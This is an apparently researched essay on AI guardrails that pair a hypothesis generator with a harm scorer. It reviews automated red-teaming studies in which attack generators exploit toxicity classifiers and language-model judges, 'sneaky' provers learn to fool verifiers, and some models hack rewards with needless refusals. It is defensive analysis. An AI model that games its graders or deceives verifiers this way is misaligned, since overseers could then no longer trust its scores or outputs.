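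Without the bonus for varied prompts, 61 of 100 sampled prompts in the falsehood task were identical. A separate task was to make GPT-2-xl, a larger GPT-2, produce toxic text. With the bonus, the share of toxic completions rose from under 1 per cent to 31 per cent, according to a classifier that stood in for a human judge. Without the bonus, the prompts consisted almost entirely of two common words repeated, and none of the completions was toxic. The generator trained against an imitation of this classifier, so the repetitive prompts may have exploited errors in the imitation, or training may have got stuck. The paper doesn't report the training scores that would show which happened.

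### When classifiers agree

*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against widespread exploitation. Hong and colleagues used the same type of RoBERTa hate-speech classifier as Lee and colleagues, and added rewards for prompts unlike those the generator had already tried. To check whether their generators had merely learned the classifier's quirks, they scored the replies of one target, Dolly-v2-7B, with two other toxicity classifiers. These scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with the RoBERTa scores, out of a maximum of 1. They concluded that the generator hadn't overfitted to a single classifier.

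These correlations do make an error peculiar to RoBERTa less likely, but they can't rule out errors that the classifiers share. Suppose each classifier's score is the sum of the true toxicity, an error common to both classifiers and an independent error of its own. If these parts are unrelated and both scores vary equally, then

correlation = (variance of true toxicity + variance of shared errors) / total variance

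A correlation of 0.95 could mean that true toxicity accounts for 95 per cent of the variance, or that it accounts for 5 per cent and shared errors for 90. Two classifiers that both react to alarming words will agree closely about harmless text that contains those words. Correlation also doesn't reveal constant errors, because adding 0.3 to every score from one classifier wouldn't change it.

Hong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to label 3,000 replies from each method. Of these replies, 20.9 per cent were classed as toxic by RoBERTa but not by GPT-4. The paper's summary figure puts GPT-4's agreement with RoBERTa's toxic verdicts at 71 per cent, but the labels on the accompanying table imply about 53 per cent. Either way, a large share of the replies that RoBERTa classed as toxic were not toxic by GPT-4's labels, despite the high correlations. A narrow definition of toxicity can't explain this,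 because GPT-4's instructions covered anything that might make anyone uncomfortable.

Another experiment in the same paper gives the clearest reason for doubt. Dolly, which hadn't been trained on human preferences, often gave toxic replies. Hong and colleagues next attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, which had been trained this way. The reward now came from a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. A ToxiGen classifier was also one of the two that had agreed with the original RoBERTa scores. Meta had tested Llama-2-7b-chat with the classifier now used for the reward and a fixed set of prompts, and found no toxic replies. Hong and colleagues' generator found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier labelled toxic.

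Nearly all the replies printed in the paper as successful attacks are polite non-answers. One says that cats can't be friends with humans and scores 0.99. Another says that playing college football isn't a real or safe activity and scores 0.51. Several are silly or wrong, and one about a Chinese cook might offend, but few readers would call them toxic.

The published replies are a selection, so they don't show how many of the 196 were false alarms. If this run generated about 40,000 prompts, as its set-up implies, a false-positive rate of half a per cent would be enough to produce about 200 hits even if no reply was toxic. Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the same model, and none of those people's 100 prompts produced a reply that scored above 0.5. The researchers took this as a sign of how powerful the automated search was. Another explanation is that the people were trying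 to get toxic replies, while the generator was trained to get high scores.

### Language models as judges

Later systems often use a language model as the judge, with written instructions for each case. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system built at OpenAI. Its generators were about the size of GPT-3.5 and attacked GPT-4 Turbo. One of the two judges was OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The other was a language model that answered a yes-or-no question about a specific goal, such as whether the reply explained how to commit a particular crime.

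A generator trained only on the moderation score succeeded 96 per cent of the time by that score and never by the goal-specific judge. The replies may still have been harmful in some other way, since the generator earned nothing for pursuing the specific goals. Its attacks had also become nearly identical. Beutel and colleagues then trained generators on the average of the two scores, together with rewards for variety. These generators succeeded between 79 and 89 per cent of the time by the moderation score, but only 3 to 15 per cent of the time by the goal-specific judge. The researchers observed that the generators often optimised mainly for the moderation score.

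An average allows this because a reply with a moderation score of 1 and a goal score of 0 still gets half the maximum, whereas multiplying the two would give zero. Beutel and colleagues did multiply the other parts of the reward, such as success and variety, so that the generator couldn't score well while failing at any one of them. The guardrail's product of plausibility and harm has the same advantage, as long as neither score is badly inflated.

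They also call exploitation of automated graders an open problem, because a generator can look successful by finding a weakness in either the target or the grader. They saw some anecdotal signs that narrower questions help.

By 2026, developers were adding explicit rules against such exploits. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) uses a safety evaluator that scores a reply 0 if safe, 1/2 if controversial and 1 if unsafe. Training on this score alone can produce replies that receive a high reward but have drifted from the harmful request the generator was supposed to pursue. The method therefore gives no reward unless the generator's attack stays similar enough to the original request. Earlier methods compared the request with the target's reply, so they had to query the target before they could reject an off-topic attack.

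Drift of this kind could affect a guardrail even if its harm scorer were perfect. For example, the hypothesis that the hospital is about to flood predicts harm to patients whether or not anyone updates the pumps. Its high harm score would be correct, but wouldn't measure the update's effect. The guardrail's criterion would miss this because it doesn't compare the action with doing nothing.

*GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a model that is learning to resist it. A rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. Two filters guard against exploits. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change to it, because the reply would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. The second filter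 is a plausibility constraint on a harm-seeking generator, but it is easier to apply than the guardrail's because developers can compare attacks with many real conversations, while they have no similar collection of true hypotheses about an action that nobody has taken yet.

Models can also exploit a reward by appearing safe rather than harmful. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to detect this in models trained on safety tasks. A separate language-model judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and flags needless refusals, stock phrases and other answers that seem safe but don't do the task. The researchers then score the same answers with the original training reward to check whether the flagged answers score highest.

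The reference answer matters because whether a reply is appropriate depends on the question and its risks, which the judge can't determine from the reply's surface features. The method therefore works only where somebody can supply a good answer in advance, and a guardrail won't always have one.

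## Why does the search drift towards far-fetched or empty stories?

Even if developers fixed every problem described so far and the harm scorer were always right, the generator could still return useless hypotheses. This is because the reward combines harm with plausibility, and the outcome depends on how much weight plausibility gets.

With no weight on plausibility, the chain of coincidences wins, as the pump example showed.

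An exponent g makes the weight adjustable:

reward = P(h | D)^g × P(harm | h, action)

Setting g to 1 gives the guardrail's product criterion, and setting it to 0 ignores plausibility. For the three hazards in the pump example, the rewards are:

| g | Dosing-unit error | Tampered update | Chain of coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
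| 1 | 0.048 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

The dosing-unit error is about four times as plausible as the tampered update but only two thirds as likely to cause harm. Their rewards are equal when 4^g is about 1.5, so g is about 0.29. Above that, the dosing-unit error has the highest reward. The tampered update has the highest reward when g is between about 0.02 and 0.29, and the coincidences do only when g is below 0.02. If the generator simply looks for the highest reward, even a slight weight on plausibility rules out the coincidences.

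Developers might choose a weight below 1 to keep plausibility from dominating the reward. Posteriors can differ by many orders of magnitude, while the harm probabilities of these three hazards differ by less than a factor of two. Developers might also want more exploration. Bengio points out that sampling from a trained generator can't reveal the hypotheses it has missed, because it almost never proposes them, so he also wants samples from a more exploratory generator. A simple way to get one is to flatten the reward with an exponent below 1.

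### Strength in numbers

The chain of coincidences covers many different stories. One version has a low battery and a distracted nurse, another has a silenced alarm and a mislabelled bag, and twenty such yes-or-no details give about a million versions. Suppose the posterior of 0.0001 is spread evenly over a million versions, so each has a posterior of 10^-10, and harm is still certain in all of them.

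At g = 1, the split makes no difference to a generator that samples in proportion to reward. The million rewards still add up to 0.0001, and coincidences make up about 0.15 per cent of the proposals. At g = 0.5, each version's reward is the square root of its posterior, 10^-5, so the million rewards add up to 10, while those of all the other hypotheses add up to about 0.3. About 97 per cent of the generator's proposals are therefore coincidences, compared with 3 per cent if the story had not been split.

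For N equally likely versions with a combined posterior of P, all making harm certain, the total reward is

N × (P/N)^g = N^(1−g) × P^g

N cancels out of the total when g = 1, but when g is below 1 the total grows with N without limit. Each extra yes-or-no detail doubles the number of versions and halves the posterior of each, but at g = 0.5 it divides each version's reward by only 1.41. The total therefore grows by 41 per cent per detail, or about a thousandfold after twenty details. Far-fetched stories benefit most, because there are far more ways to combine unrelated mishaps than to make a unit error.

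A pure maximiser would avoid this problem because no single version earns more than 10^-5. This reverses the earlier comparison, where proportional sampling was safer because it kept real hazards among the proposals.

Exponents above 1 have the opposite fault of penalising any hazard that comes in many versions. Squaring the whole reward, as in low-temperature sampling, gives the dosing-unit error about 88 per cent of the samples when it is a single hypothesis. Splitting it into a hundred equally likely versions, one for each drug in the pump's library, reduces their combined share to about 7 per cent.

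Developers who want to favour severe hazards can avoid both faults by leaving the posterior unchanged and raising the harm probability to a power. Lee and colleagues' red-teaming reward had this form, with toxicity raised to the tenth power. Applied to the pumps, this reward ranks the hypotheses exactly as g = 0.1 does. A proportional sampler would propose the tampered update about 92 per cent of the time and the coincidences about 1.3 per cent of the time, however many versions of them there were.

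### Severity without a ceiling

A probability of harm doesn't measure how many people are hurt. Replacing it with a severity score, such as the expected number of victims, would fix this but bring far-fetched stories back, even at g = 1.

Suppose the dosing-unit error would injure ten patients on average. Its posterior times its severity is 0.08 × 10 = 0.8. A story with a posterior of one in ten billion scores higher if it has more than eight billion victims, roughly everyone alive. If future generations also count, the generator can keep raising the number of victims.

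Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a dialogue that Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

A prior that favours short hypotheses doesn't prevent this. Under the prior that Bengio suggests, each extra bit of description halves a story's probability. But a short description can specify a very large number. Extending "ten to the power of ten" by another "to the power of ten" adds a fixed number of bits, and it increases the number of victims by a far larger factor than it reduces the probability. For every story there is therefore another with a higher product of probability and victims, so the search has no best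 answer.

If the second factor is a probability of harm, it can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the posterior. The chain of coincidences can't score above 0.0001, no matter how terrible its ending. The lemma that Bengio and colleagues use to prove Proposition 3.3 applies to any score that is never negative and has an upper limit, so a higher cap would also work in principle. But a severity score that runs up to 1,000 lets a story score as high as another that is a thousand times more plausible.

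Treating harm as a yes-or-no event gives one dangerous dose the same weight as a hundred deaths. To avoid this, developers could search separately for each grade of harm and set a stricter limit for the worst.

### Something goes wrong

Partial stories have the opposite weakness, because they can become more probable by stating less. For any story about a given action, and with the data taken into account,

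P(harm) ≥ P(story and harm) = P(story) × P(harm | story)

The inequality holds because every case in which the story is true and harm follows is a case of harm, so the product is a lower limit on the total risk. In the pump example, the product for the dosing-unit error is 0.048, and the total risk is 0.067.

Adding a detail to a story can only remove cases, so it can never raise the product of the story's posterior and its probability of harm. Suppose a unit error has a posterior of 0.08 and causes harm exactly when nobody notices it in time, which happens 60 per cent of the time. The product is 0.048. Adding "that nobody notices in time" to the story makes harm certain but lowers the posterior to 0.048, so the product stays the same. If the story also specifies a drug that accounts for a quarter of these cases, the product drops to 0.012.

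Removing details has the opposite effect. "The update file contains a serious fault" covers both the dosing-unit error and the tampering. Its posterior is 0.10 and its harm probability is 0.66, so the product is 0.066. "Something goes wrong and a patient gets a dangerous dose" covers every case of harm, so its product is the maximum, 0.067. That story is accurate, but it gives the hospital nothing to check or fix.

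A story that rules out nothing scores equally well. "The hospital installs the update" is certain given the action, and its harm probability is 0.067, so the product is again 0.067. This tie would make the guardrail unreliable, because the guardrail compares the winning story's own harm probability with its limit. If "something goes wrong" wins, that probability is 1 and the guardrail blocks every action. If "the hospital installs the update" wins, the guardrail uses the plain average of 0.067 and approves the pumps. Proposition 3.3 can't resolve this because it assumes complete hypotheses of which only one is true, whereas partial stories overlap and many can be true together.

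The drift towards empty stories is separate from the preference for short hypotheses. Bengio's prior gives more probability to complete hypotheses that are short because they describe a simple world. A partial story can be short because it leaves most of the world undescribed, and its probability is high because it covers many complete hypotheses.

One remedy is to set a minimum for P(harm | story) and have the generator look for the most plausible story that meets it, instead of multiplying the two. Among the five original hypotheses, a minimum of 0.5 selects the dosing-unit error, 0.8 selects the tampered update and 0.95 selects the coincidences. Running the search at several minimums would show how plausible the best story is at each level of danger. The coincidences would be reported with their posterior of 0.0001, so readers could see how implausible even the best story is at that level.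 The exponent g would also no longer affect a maximiser's choice, because it doesn't change which story is most plausible.

With a minimum of 0.5, "the hospital installs the update" no longer qualifies. "Something goes wrong" qualifies, but its posterior of 0.067 is lower than the dosing-unit error's 0.08, so the more specific story ranks higher.

The remedy still lets some vague stories through. "The update file contains a serious fault" meets the minimum and, with a posterior of 0.10, beats the dosing-unit error. Rearranging the inequality above shows that no qualifying story can have a posterior above P(harm) divided by the minimum, here about 0.134. The generator can reach that limit by writing "either a patient gets a dangerous dose or" followed by a harmless event of equal probability. Designers would also have to restrict the form of a story, for example by requiring it to name one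 specific cause and forbidding either-or statements.

A fixed minimum harm probability can also hide a large risk. For example, a minimum of 0.5 would exclude a story with a posterior of 0.5 and a harm probability of 0.4, even though that story would add 0.2 to the total risk, about three times as much as all the stories in the pump table combined.

### Collisions the car couldn't avoid

Engineers who test self-driving cars have used a search of this kind, called adaptive stress testing, for years. It was first applied to an aircraft collision avoidance system, and it uses a simulator to look for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. In effect, it sets the minimum probability of harm at 1 and maximises plausibility. Every sequence is fully specified, so vagueness isn't a problem, but many of the results were still uninformative.

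*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 miles per hour. The search controlled the pedestrians' movements and the amount of noise in the car's sensors. Its reward included a heavy penalty for ending without a collision and a small penalty for each movement or sensor error that departed from the predictions of a simple statistical model.

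The search found collisions from all three starting arrangements, but in two of them the pedestrian was to blame, so the designers learned nothing about how to improve the car. In one of these, a lone pedestrian walked into the road and turned towards the car. The third arrangement exposed a real fault in the driving program, which ignored people until they were in the road and so had very little time to react to somebody stepping off the kerb.

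Koren and colleagues traced the unhelpful results to the definition of failure, which included any collision, and proposed counting only those for which the car was responsible. The reward already had a term that penalised unlikely events, but it was crude. It was based on a model in which pedestrians on average keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, whatever the traffic does. A more realistic model might have given a much lower probability to a pedestrian walking into a car.

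Corso, Du and colleagues put the proposal into practice in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules under which a road user is responsible for an accident if it failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous. Their new reward counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set fraction of the simulation.

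With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Every collision recorded with the new reward involved some improper driving, and in most, the car was driving improperly for more than a quarter of the time. The new reward partly guarantees this result because it is given only for such collisions, but the search still had to find them. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

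Corso and colleagues tried to reduce repetition in a separate experiment. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians and counted it as a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. All 25 failures from the original search were of the same kind. The lead car stopped well before the crossing, and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The researchers next gave the search a bonus for finding paths unlike those it had already found. This run also returned 25 failures, four because the lead car braked too little and six because the second car followed too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15, so the variety bonus helped but did not replace a test of responsibility. The researchers left combining the bonus with such a test for later work.

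For the pump guardrail, the equivalent of an unavoidable collision is the flood hypothesis, which predicts harm with or without the update. The guardrail could require a minimum for the difference the action makes instead of a minimum for harm:

P(harm | story, action) − P(harm | story, no action)

The flood would then score close to zero, while the dosing-unit error would keep nearly all of its 0.6 if the existing software is safe. Calculating the difference requires two estimates from the harm scorer, and the error in the difference can be larger than the error in either estimate. The car researchers had an easier task because their simulator showed whether a collision had happened and the driving rules determined who was at fault.

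### When detail looks like evidence

All of these calculations use correct posteriors, but a working guardrail would have to rely on a learned plausibility scorer. Bengio notes that developers can sample hypotheses from the generator, check them against data and train the generator to drop those that don't fit. This works for stories that contradict the evidence, but the chain of coincidences doesn't contradict any, because the mishaps haven't happened yet. Its posterior is low because so many mishaps are unlikely to combine, and the scorer has to estimate that without help from this check.

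People often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983 as the conjunction fallacy. The usual example, which *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reprints, is about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, people frequently choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) points out that no Bayesian model can make this mistake. However, a neural network trained to imitate a Bayesian model can make it.

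In the pump example, "a contractor angry about an unpaid invoice altered the file" can't be more probable than "somebody altered the file", which has a posterior of 0.0199. But the invoice supplies a motive, which makes the story easier to believe. If the scorer gave the contractor story 0.06, its product would be 0.054 and it would beat the dosing-unit error. Overrating detailed stories in this way pushes the search towards vivid ones, while correct posteriors push it towards vague ones, and the two effects won't necessarily balance.

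Recent general-purpose language models commit the fallacy less often than people do. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 a task that a large group of people had already done. GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8 per cent of its judgments and people in 58.5 per cent, according to Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Cho and Koshiyama report in *OptimismBench* (2026) that five models broke the rule at rates between 0 and 10 per cent on 50 test items.

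A guardrail has to check every action before it happens, so its scorer may have to be a faster and cheaper model. One such model, Jev, returns probabilities and choices instead of text, and was trained to make those probabilities match real outcomes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev answered a well-known conjunction problem correctly in all 500 trials, but answered an edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent. Across 30 further scenarios, it chose the impossible answer in 54 per cent of responses. It was always right on eleven of these scenarios and always wrong on nine.

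The contrast between the two versions suggests that familiar problems are a poor test, although Imperatrice and colleagues say it doesn't prove that Jev had memorised the original. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) reports the same weakness in eight language models. Their performance on probability problems fell by more than 20 per cent when familiar problems were disguised, and by up to 34 per cent when the prompt contained misleading suggestions. A plausibility scorer would face both difficulties, because it would be judging new stories written by a generator rewarded for high scores.

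How developers ask for a probability also affects the rating. Jhang compared asking about each statement in a separate call with asking about related statements together. With separate calls, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the conjunction 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, than when they rated the statements together. Claude and one of the Gemini settings still rated the conjunction below that part on average, so the increase doesn't mean that the models usually committed the fallacy. But a guardrail that scored each story in its own call would be using the worse method, and an error of two or three points is larger than the whole posterior of the tampered update.

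Very small probabilities are also difficult to score. One of Jhang's test items describes a keen birdwatcher and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, GPT-6.1 Sol gave figures from 0.5 to 5 per cent, which are reasonable for that question. But a scorer that never went below 0.5 per cent would give each of the million coincidences a probability of 0.005 instead of 10^-10. Their rewards would add up to 5,000, and a proportional sampler would propose almost nothing else, even at g = 1.

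Splitting a story into versions can also inflate its total plausibility more directly. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Jev gives an either-or statement a probability that is, on average, 0.137 lower than the sum of the probabilities it gives the parts. The two figures should be equal because the parts are mutually exclusive. At g = 1, the number of versions cancels out only if the scorer's probabilities for the versions add up to its probability for the whole story.

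Cho and Koshiyama's results suggest another way for detail to mislead a scorer. They added one sentence to a scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of industry experience or had never run a start-up. Switching from a favourable sentence to an unfavourable one changed GPT-5.4's estimate of the chance of success by 20.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet's by 25.8. The estimate should change somewhat, because a founder's experience is evidence about the company. But a sentence that a generator adds to a hypothesis is an assumption, so it should make the hypothesis less probable. A scorer that treats "the contractor was angry about an unpaid invoice" as a known fact will estimate how likely an angry contractor is to tamper with the file, without accounting for how unlikely it is that this contractor exists.

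The tests of language models all use fixed sets of questions, but a generator trained on the scorer's output would learn to produce whichever stories the scorer overrates, as in red-teaming. An error rate of a few per cent could therefore matter as much as Jev's 54 per cent.

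## Why can training the generator and evaluator against each other become unstable?

When a generator exploits a faulty scorer, the obvious repair is to label the exploits correctly, retrain the evaluator on them and then train the generator against it again. In the pump example, a retrained harm scorer would stop giving the alarming-logs hypothesis 0.95, and the generator would have to look for another high-scoring hypothesis. After enough rounds, the generator should run out of exploits.

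Each repair to the evaluator changes which hypotheses get the highest reward. Once the generator has adapted, the evaluator has to score hypotheses unlike those in its latest training data. Each model can keep improving against the current version of the other without either getting better overall.

### A game with two numbers

The smallest example of this has one number per player. Let x be how much more alarming language the generator uses than the facts justify, and let y be how much the harm scorer overrates such language. Negative values mean too little alarming language, or too little credit for it. The payoff is the product of the two:

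payoff = x × y

The generator tries to raise the payoff and the evaluator tries to lower it. When both numbers are zero, neither player can gain by changing its own number alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and here also the outcome the developers want.

In training, each player repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that improves its own result. If both step at the same time, with step size h, then

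- new x = x + h × y
- new y = y − h × x

Suppose the scorer initially overrates alarming words while the generator uses the right amount. The generator learns to use more of them, and the scorer learns to give them less credit. When the credit reaches the right level, the generator is still using too many, so the scorer keeps lowering the credit until alarming words count as a sign that nothing is wrong. The generator then drops them, even where they would be accurate. Eventually the scorer raises the credit again, and the cycle repeats.

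Squaring the two updates and adding them shows what happens to the distance from equilibrium:

new x² + new y² = (1 + h²) × (x² + y²)

With steps of 0.1, the squared distance grows by a factor of 1.01 each time. After 100 steps, the players have circled about one and a half times and the distance has grown about 1.64-fold. Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it, because 1 + h² is greater than 1 for any step size h.

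If only the evaluator is slowed down, the spiral still widens, but more slowly. With a generator step size of a and an evaluator step size of b, the growth factor becomes 1 + ab (for a suitably weighted distance). If the players take turns instead of moving together, the distance stops growing, but they circle forever. Giving the evaluator several steps per turn doesn't end the circling, and with more than 400 steps of 0.1 per turn, the players spiral outwards again.

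Damping does solve the problem. It pulls each number back towards zero in proportion to its size. With damping of strength g on both players, the factor for the squared distance is

(1 − h × g)² + h²

For steps of 0.1 and damping of 0.1, this is 0.9901, and after 100 steps the distance shrinks to about 61 per cent of its initial value. The damping must be strong enough for the step size. If developers damp only the evaluator, a strength of 0.1 exactly cancels the growth, so the players keep circling. A strength of 0.2 makes them converge.

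### The same circle in image generators

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train almost exactly this way. A generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, each training against the other. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this setup to two parameters. All the real data are at zero, the generator always outputs a single number x, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope y. The training objective depends only on the product of x and y.

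They proved that simultaneous steps always move outwards, whatever the step size. With alternating steps, the two models cycled stably and showed no sign of converging. Letting them learn at different speeds, a remedy other researchers had proposed, didn't help on this example. The overshoot described above is the cause, because the discriminator's slope is steepest when the generator reaches the right output, and nothing pushes the slope back to zero.

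Mescheder and colleagues proved that training converges with a penalty on the discriminator's slope, provided it starts close enough to the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. They extended the proof to larger GANs under further conditions. When they trained on large image collections, the penalty kept training stable, while training without it soon collapsed into producing a few kinds of image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) shows that a newer training objective gives the same two-parameter game, apart from a constant, and that training still runs in circles without regularisation.

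The comparison with a guardrail has limits. A discriminator should end up giving every input the same score, because a perfect generator leaves it nothing to distinguish, so pulling it towards zero pulls it towards the right answer. A harm scorer has to keep giving different scores, such as 0.6 for the dosing-unit error and 0.001 for a harmless update. Developers don't know the ideal scorer, so they would probably have to damp towards an earlier version, which has faults of its own. In the two-number game, if damping pulls the scorer towards 1 instead of 0, the players settle about 0.1 away from the equilibrium with damping of 0.1, and about 0.7 away with damping of 1. Stronger damping makes training steadier but preserves more of the old scorer's faults.

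The game also assumes that the evaluator gains exactly what the generator loses. If a scorer's training target doesn't depend on the generator, and the scorer has enough capacity and correct labels to learn that target everywhere, nothing would make it circle. Circling becomes a risk when capacity or labels run short, because the scorer then has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on what the generator is currently proposing.

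### Old exploits and lost repairs

With larger models, the generator can circle back to old exploits. Suppose the pump generator has two tricks, alarming test logs and invented incident reports. Developers retrain the harm scorer to ignore the logs, and the generator switches to invented reports. They then retrain the scorer only on the reports. If the scorer starts giving more credit for alarming logs during this second retraining, the generator can go back to its first trick. Every round looks like progress because the scorer stops rewarding the latest exploit.

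This can happen because the scorer is too small to hold both repairs, or because it forgets. Neural networks store everything they have learned in the same parameters, so training on new examples can overwrite what they learned from old ones. The remedy for forgetting is replay, which means keeping old exploits in the training data. Replay adds little overhead, but it only protects against exploits that have already been found and labelled.

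Replay alone doesn't stop the circling in the two-number game. A scorer that trains on an average of old and new proposals reacts late to the generator's latest move, and the delay makes the spiral widen faster. The game is also too small to show how replay can help, because a scorer with only one number can't keep corrections for two opposite faults at once, though a large network may be able to.

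The best evidence on replay comes from an OpenAI experiment that combined replay with restarts. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on grade-school mathematics. A "prover" wrote solutions, and a smaller "verifier" estimated whether they were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it was in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it was in the "sneaky" role.

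Both models started each round from their original parameters. Only the verifier's training data changed; it came equally from the provers of all earlier rounds and contained as many correct as incorrect solutions. Restarting prevents the verifier from forgetting old repairs, because it learns them all together, and makes the prover search afresh instead of continuing from its last exploit.

The verifiers did become harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with new sneaky provers trained on three kinds of reward. After the first round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds kept succeeding until the fifth round.

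Training became unstable and produced weak provers when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two had equal power, the verifier didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. A guardrail built from two copies of one model might therefore be a bad design.

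Progress also depended on the details of the reward. Under a version that put correctness (or, for the sneaky role, incorrectness) ahead of persuasion, the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose again only from round 5. The researchers hypothesise that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to recognise correct mathematics.

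Every round relied on a program that compared the prover's answers with known ones. A developer repairing a harm scorer has no known answers to compare against, so people or other models would have to label the exploits, and any errors in their labels would carry over into the next version of the scorer.

### When "alarming" comes to mean "false"

A harm scorer can also learn from the generator's style. If most of the alarming hypotheses in its training data are fakes, it may learn that alarming hypotheses are usually false. This is true of that data, but elsewhere it could lead the scorer to dismiss real harms.

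Suppose developers retrain the scorer on 10,000 alarming hypotheses from the generator, of which 100 are sound, meaning that they do imply serious harm. If the scorer can't distinguish the sound ones from the fakes, its best option is to score each one 0.01. It is then perfectly calibrated on this data, because 1 per cent of the hypotheses it scores at 0.01 are sound. In ordinary use, alarming hypotheses might come from hospital engineers, or from a generator that hasn't trained against this scorer, and 30 per cent of them might be sound. The scorer would still give each one 0.01 instead of 0.30, understating the danger thirtyfold. If the guardrail's limit were 0.1, it would approve actions that it should block.

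Testing the scorer on more of the generator's output wouldn't reveal the problem, because the score is correct there. Using only the trained generator in the guardrail wouldn't be enough either, because its mix of sound and false hypotheses changes with each retraining. A score calibrated on one version can therefore be wrong for the next. A low score also removes the reward for proposing real hazards in alarming terms, so the generator may stop proposing those hazards altogether.

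Developers can correct the frequencies by reweighting the training data. They would count each sound example 30 times and each fake about 0.71 times, so that sound examples make up 30 per cent of the weighted total. To find that 30 per cent figure, they would have to collect and label cases from ordinary use. Also, 10,000 examples with such unequal weights are only about as informative as 1,050 equally weighted ones.

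A more serious limitation is that reweighting assumes the generator's fakes are like ordinary false alarms, only more common. A generator trained to fool the scorer produces fakes that differ from an engineer's honest mistakes, and reweighting doesn't remove that difference. Adding ordinary cases to the training data is safer when developers have enough of them.

Kirchner and colleagues avoided part of the problem by balancing correct and incorrect solutions. However, they mainly trained the verifier to rank solutions, so its scores weren't probabilities. Such scores are enough to pick the better of two solutions, but a guardrail has to compare a probability with a limit.

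### Retraining the target instead of the scorer

Researchers in automated red-teaming have mostly avoided these problems by keeping the classifier fixed and retraining the model under attack. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) is the closest example to the guardrail proposal. Its attacker is a GFlowNet, and two co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, are affiliated with LawZero.

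The goal was to stop the attacker from repeating itself. Even a GFlowNet, which should sample widely, tended to settle on prompts that were easy to find. The paper includes three prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet attacker, and they are all requests for help finding out where somebody lives. Standard measures of variety can miss this repetition because the prompts differ in wording.

*Active Attacks* trains an attacker in rounds, using a fixed classifier, Llama-Guard-2, to supply the reward. Successful prompts go into a permanent collection. At the end of each round, the target trains on refusals to all the collected prompts so that they stop earning reward. The researchers then reset the attacker to its original parameters and clear its memory of recent attempts. After the last round, they train one attacker to imitate the whole collection and use that attacker's prompts for the final safety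 training. This keeps the final target from depending too much on the order in which the attacks were found.

*Active Attacks* compares its method with an ordinary GFlowNet by training one target on each method's prompts, then attacking each target with the other method's prompts. The *Active Attacks* prompts succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against the GFlowNet-trained target, while the GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against the target trained on *Active Attacks* prompts. The paper presents this as a more than 400-fold gain, but the ratio reflects both better attacks and better defences because the two figures come from different attackers and different targets.

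Other results support this. Across four target models, safety training on the *Active Attacks* prompts blocked 99.7 per cent of attacks from all the methods tested, compared with 91.0 per cent for the GFlowNet prompts and 39.6 per cent without any such training. Training on prompts found by attacking one small model also protected nine others, which blocked between 97.5 and 99.4 per cent of attacks. The extra safety training added 1 hour 18 minutes to a run of 22 hours 34 minutes, or 5.76 per cent.

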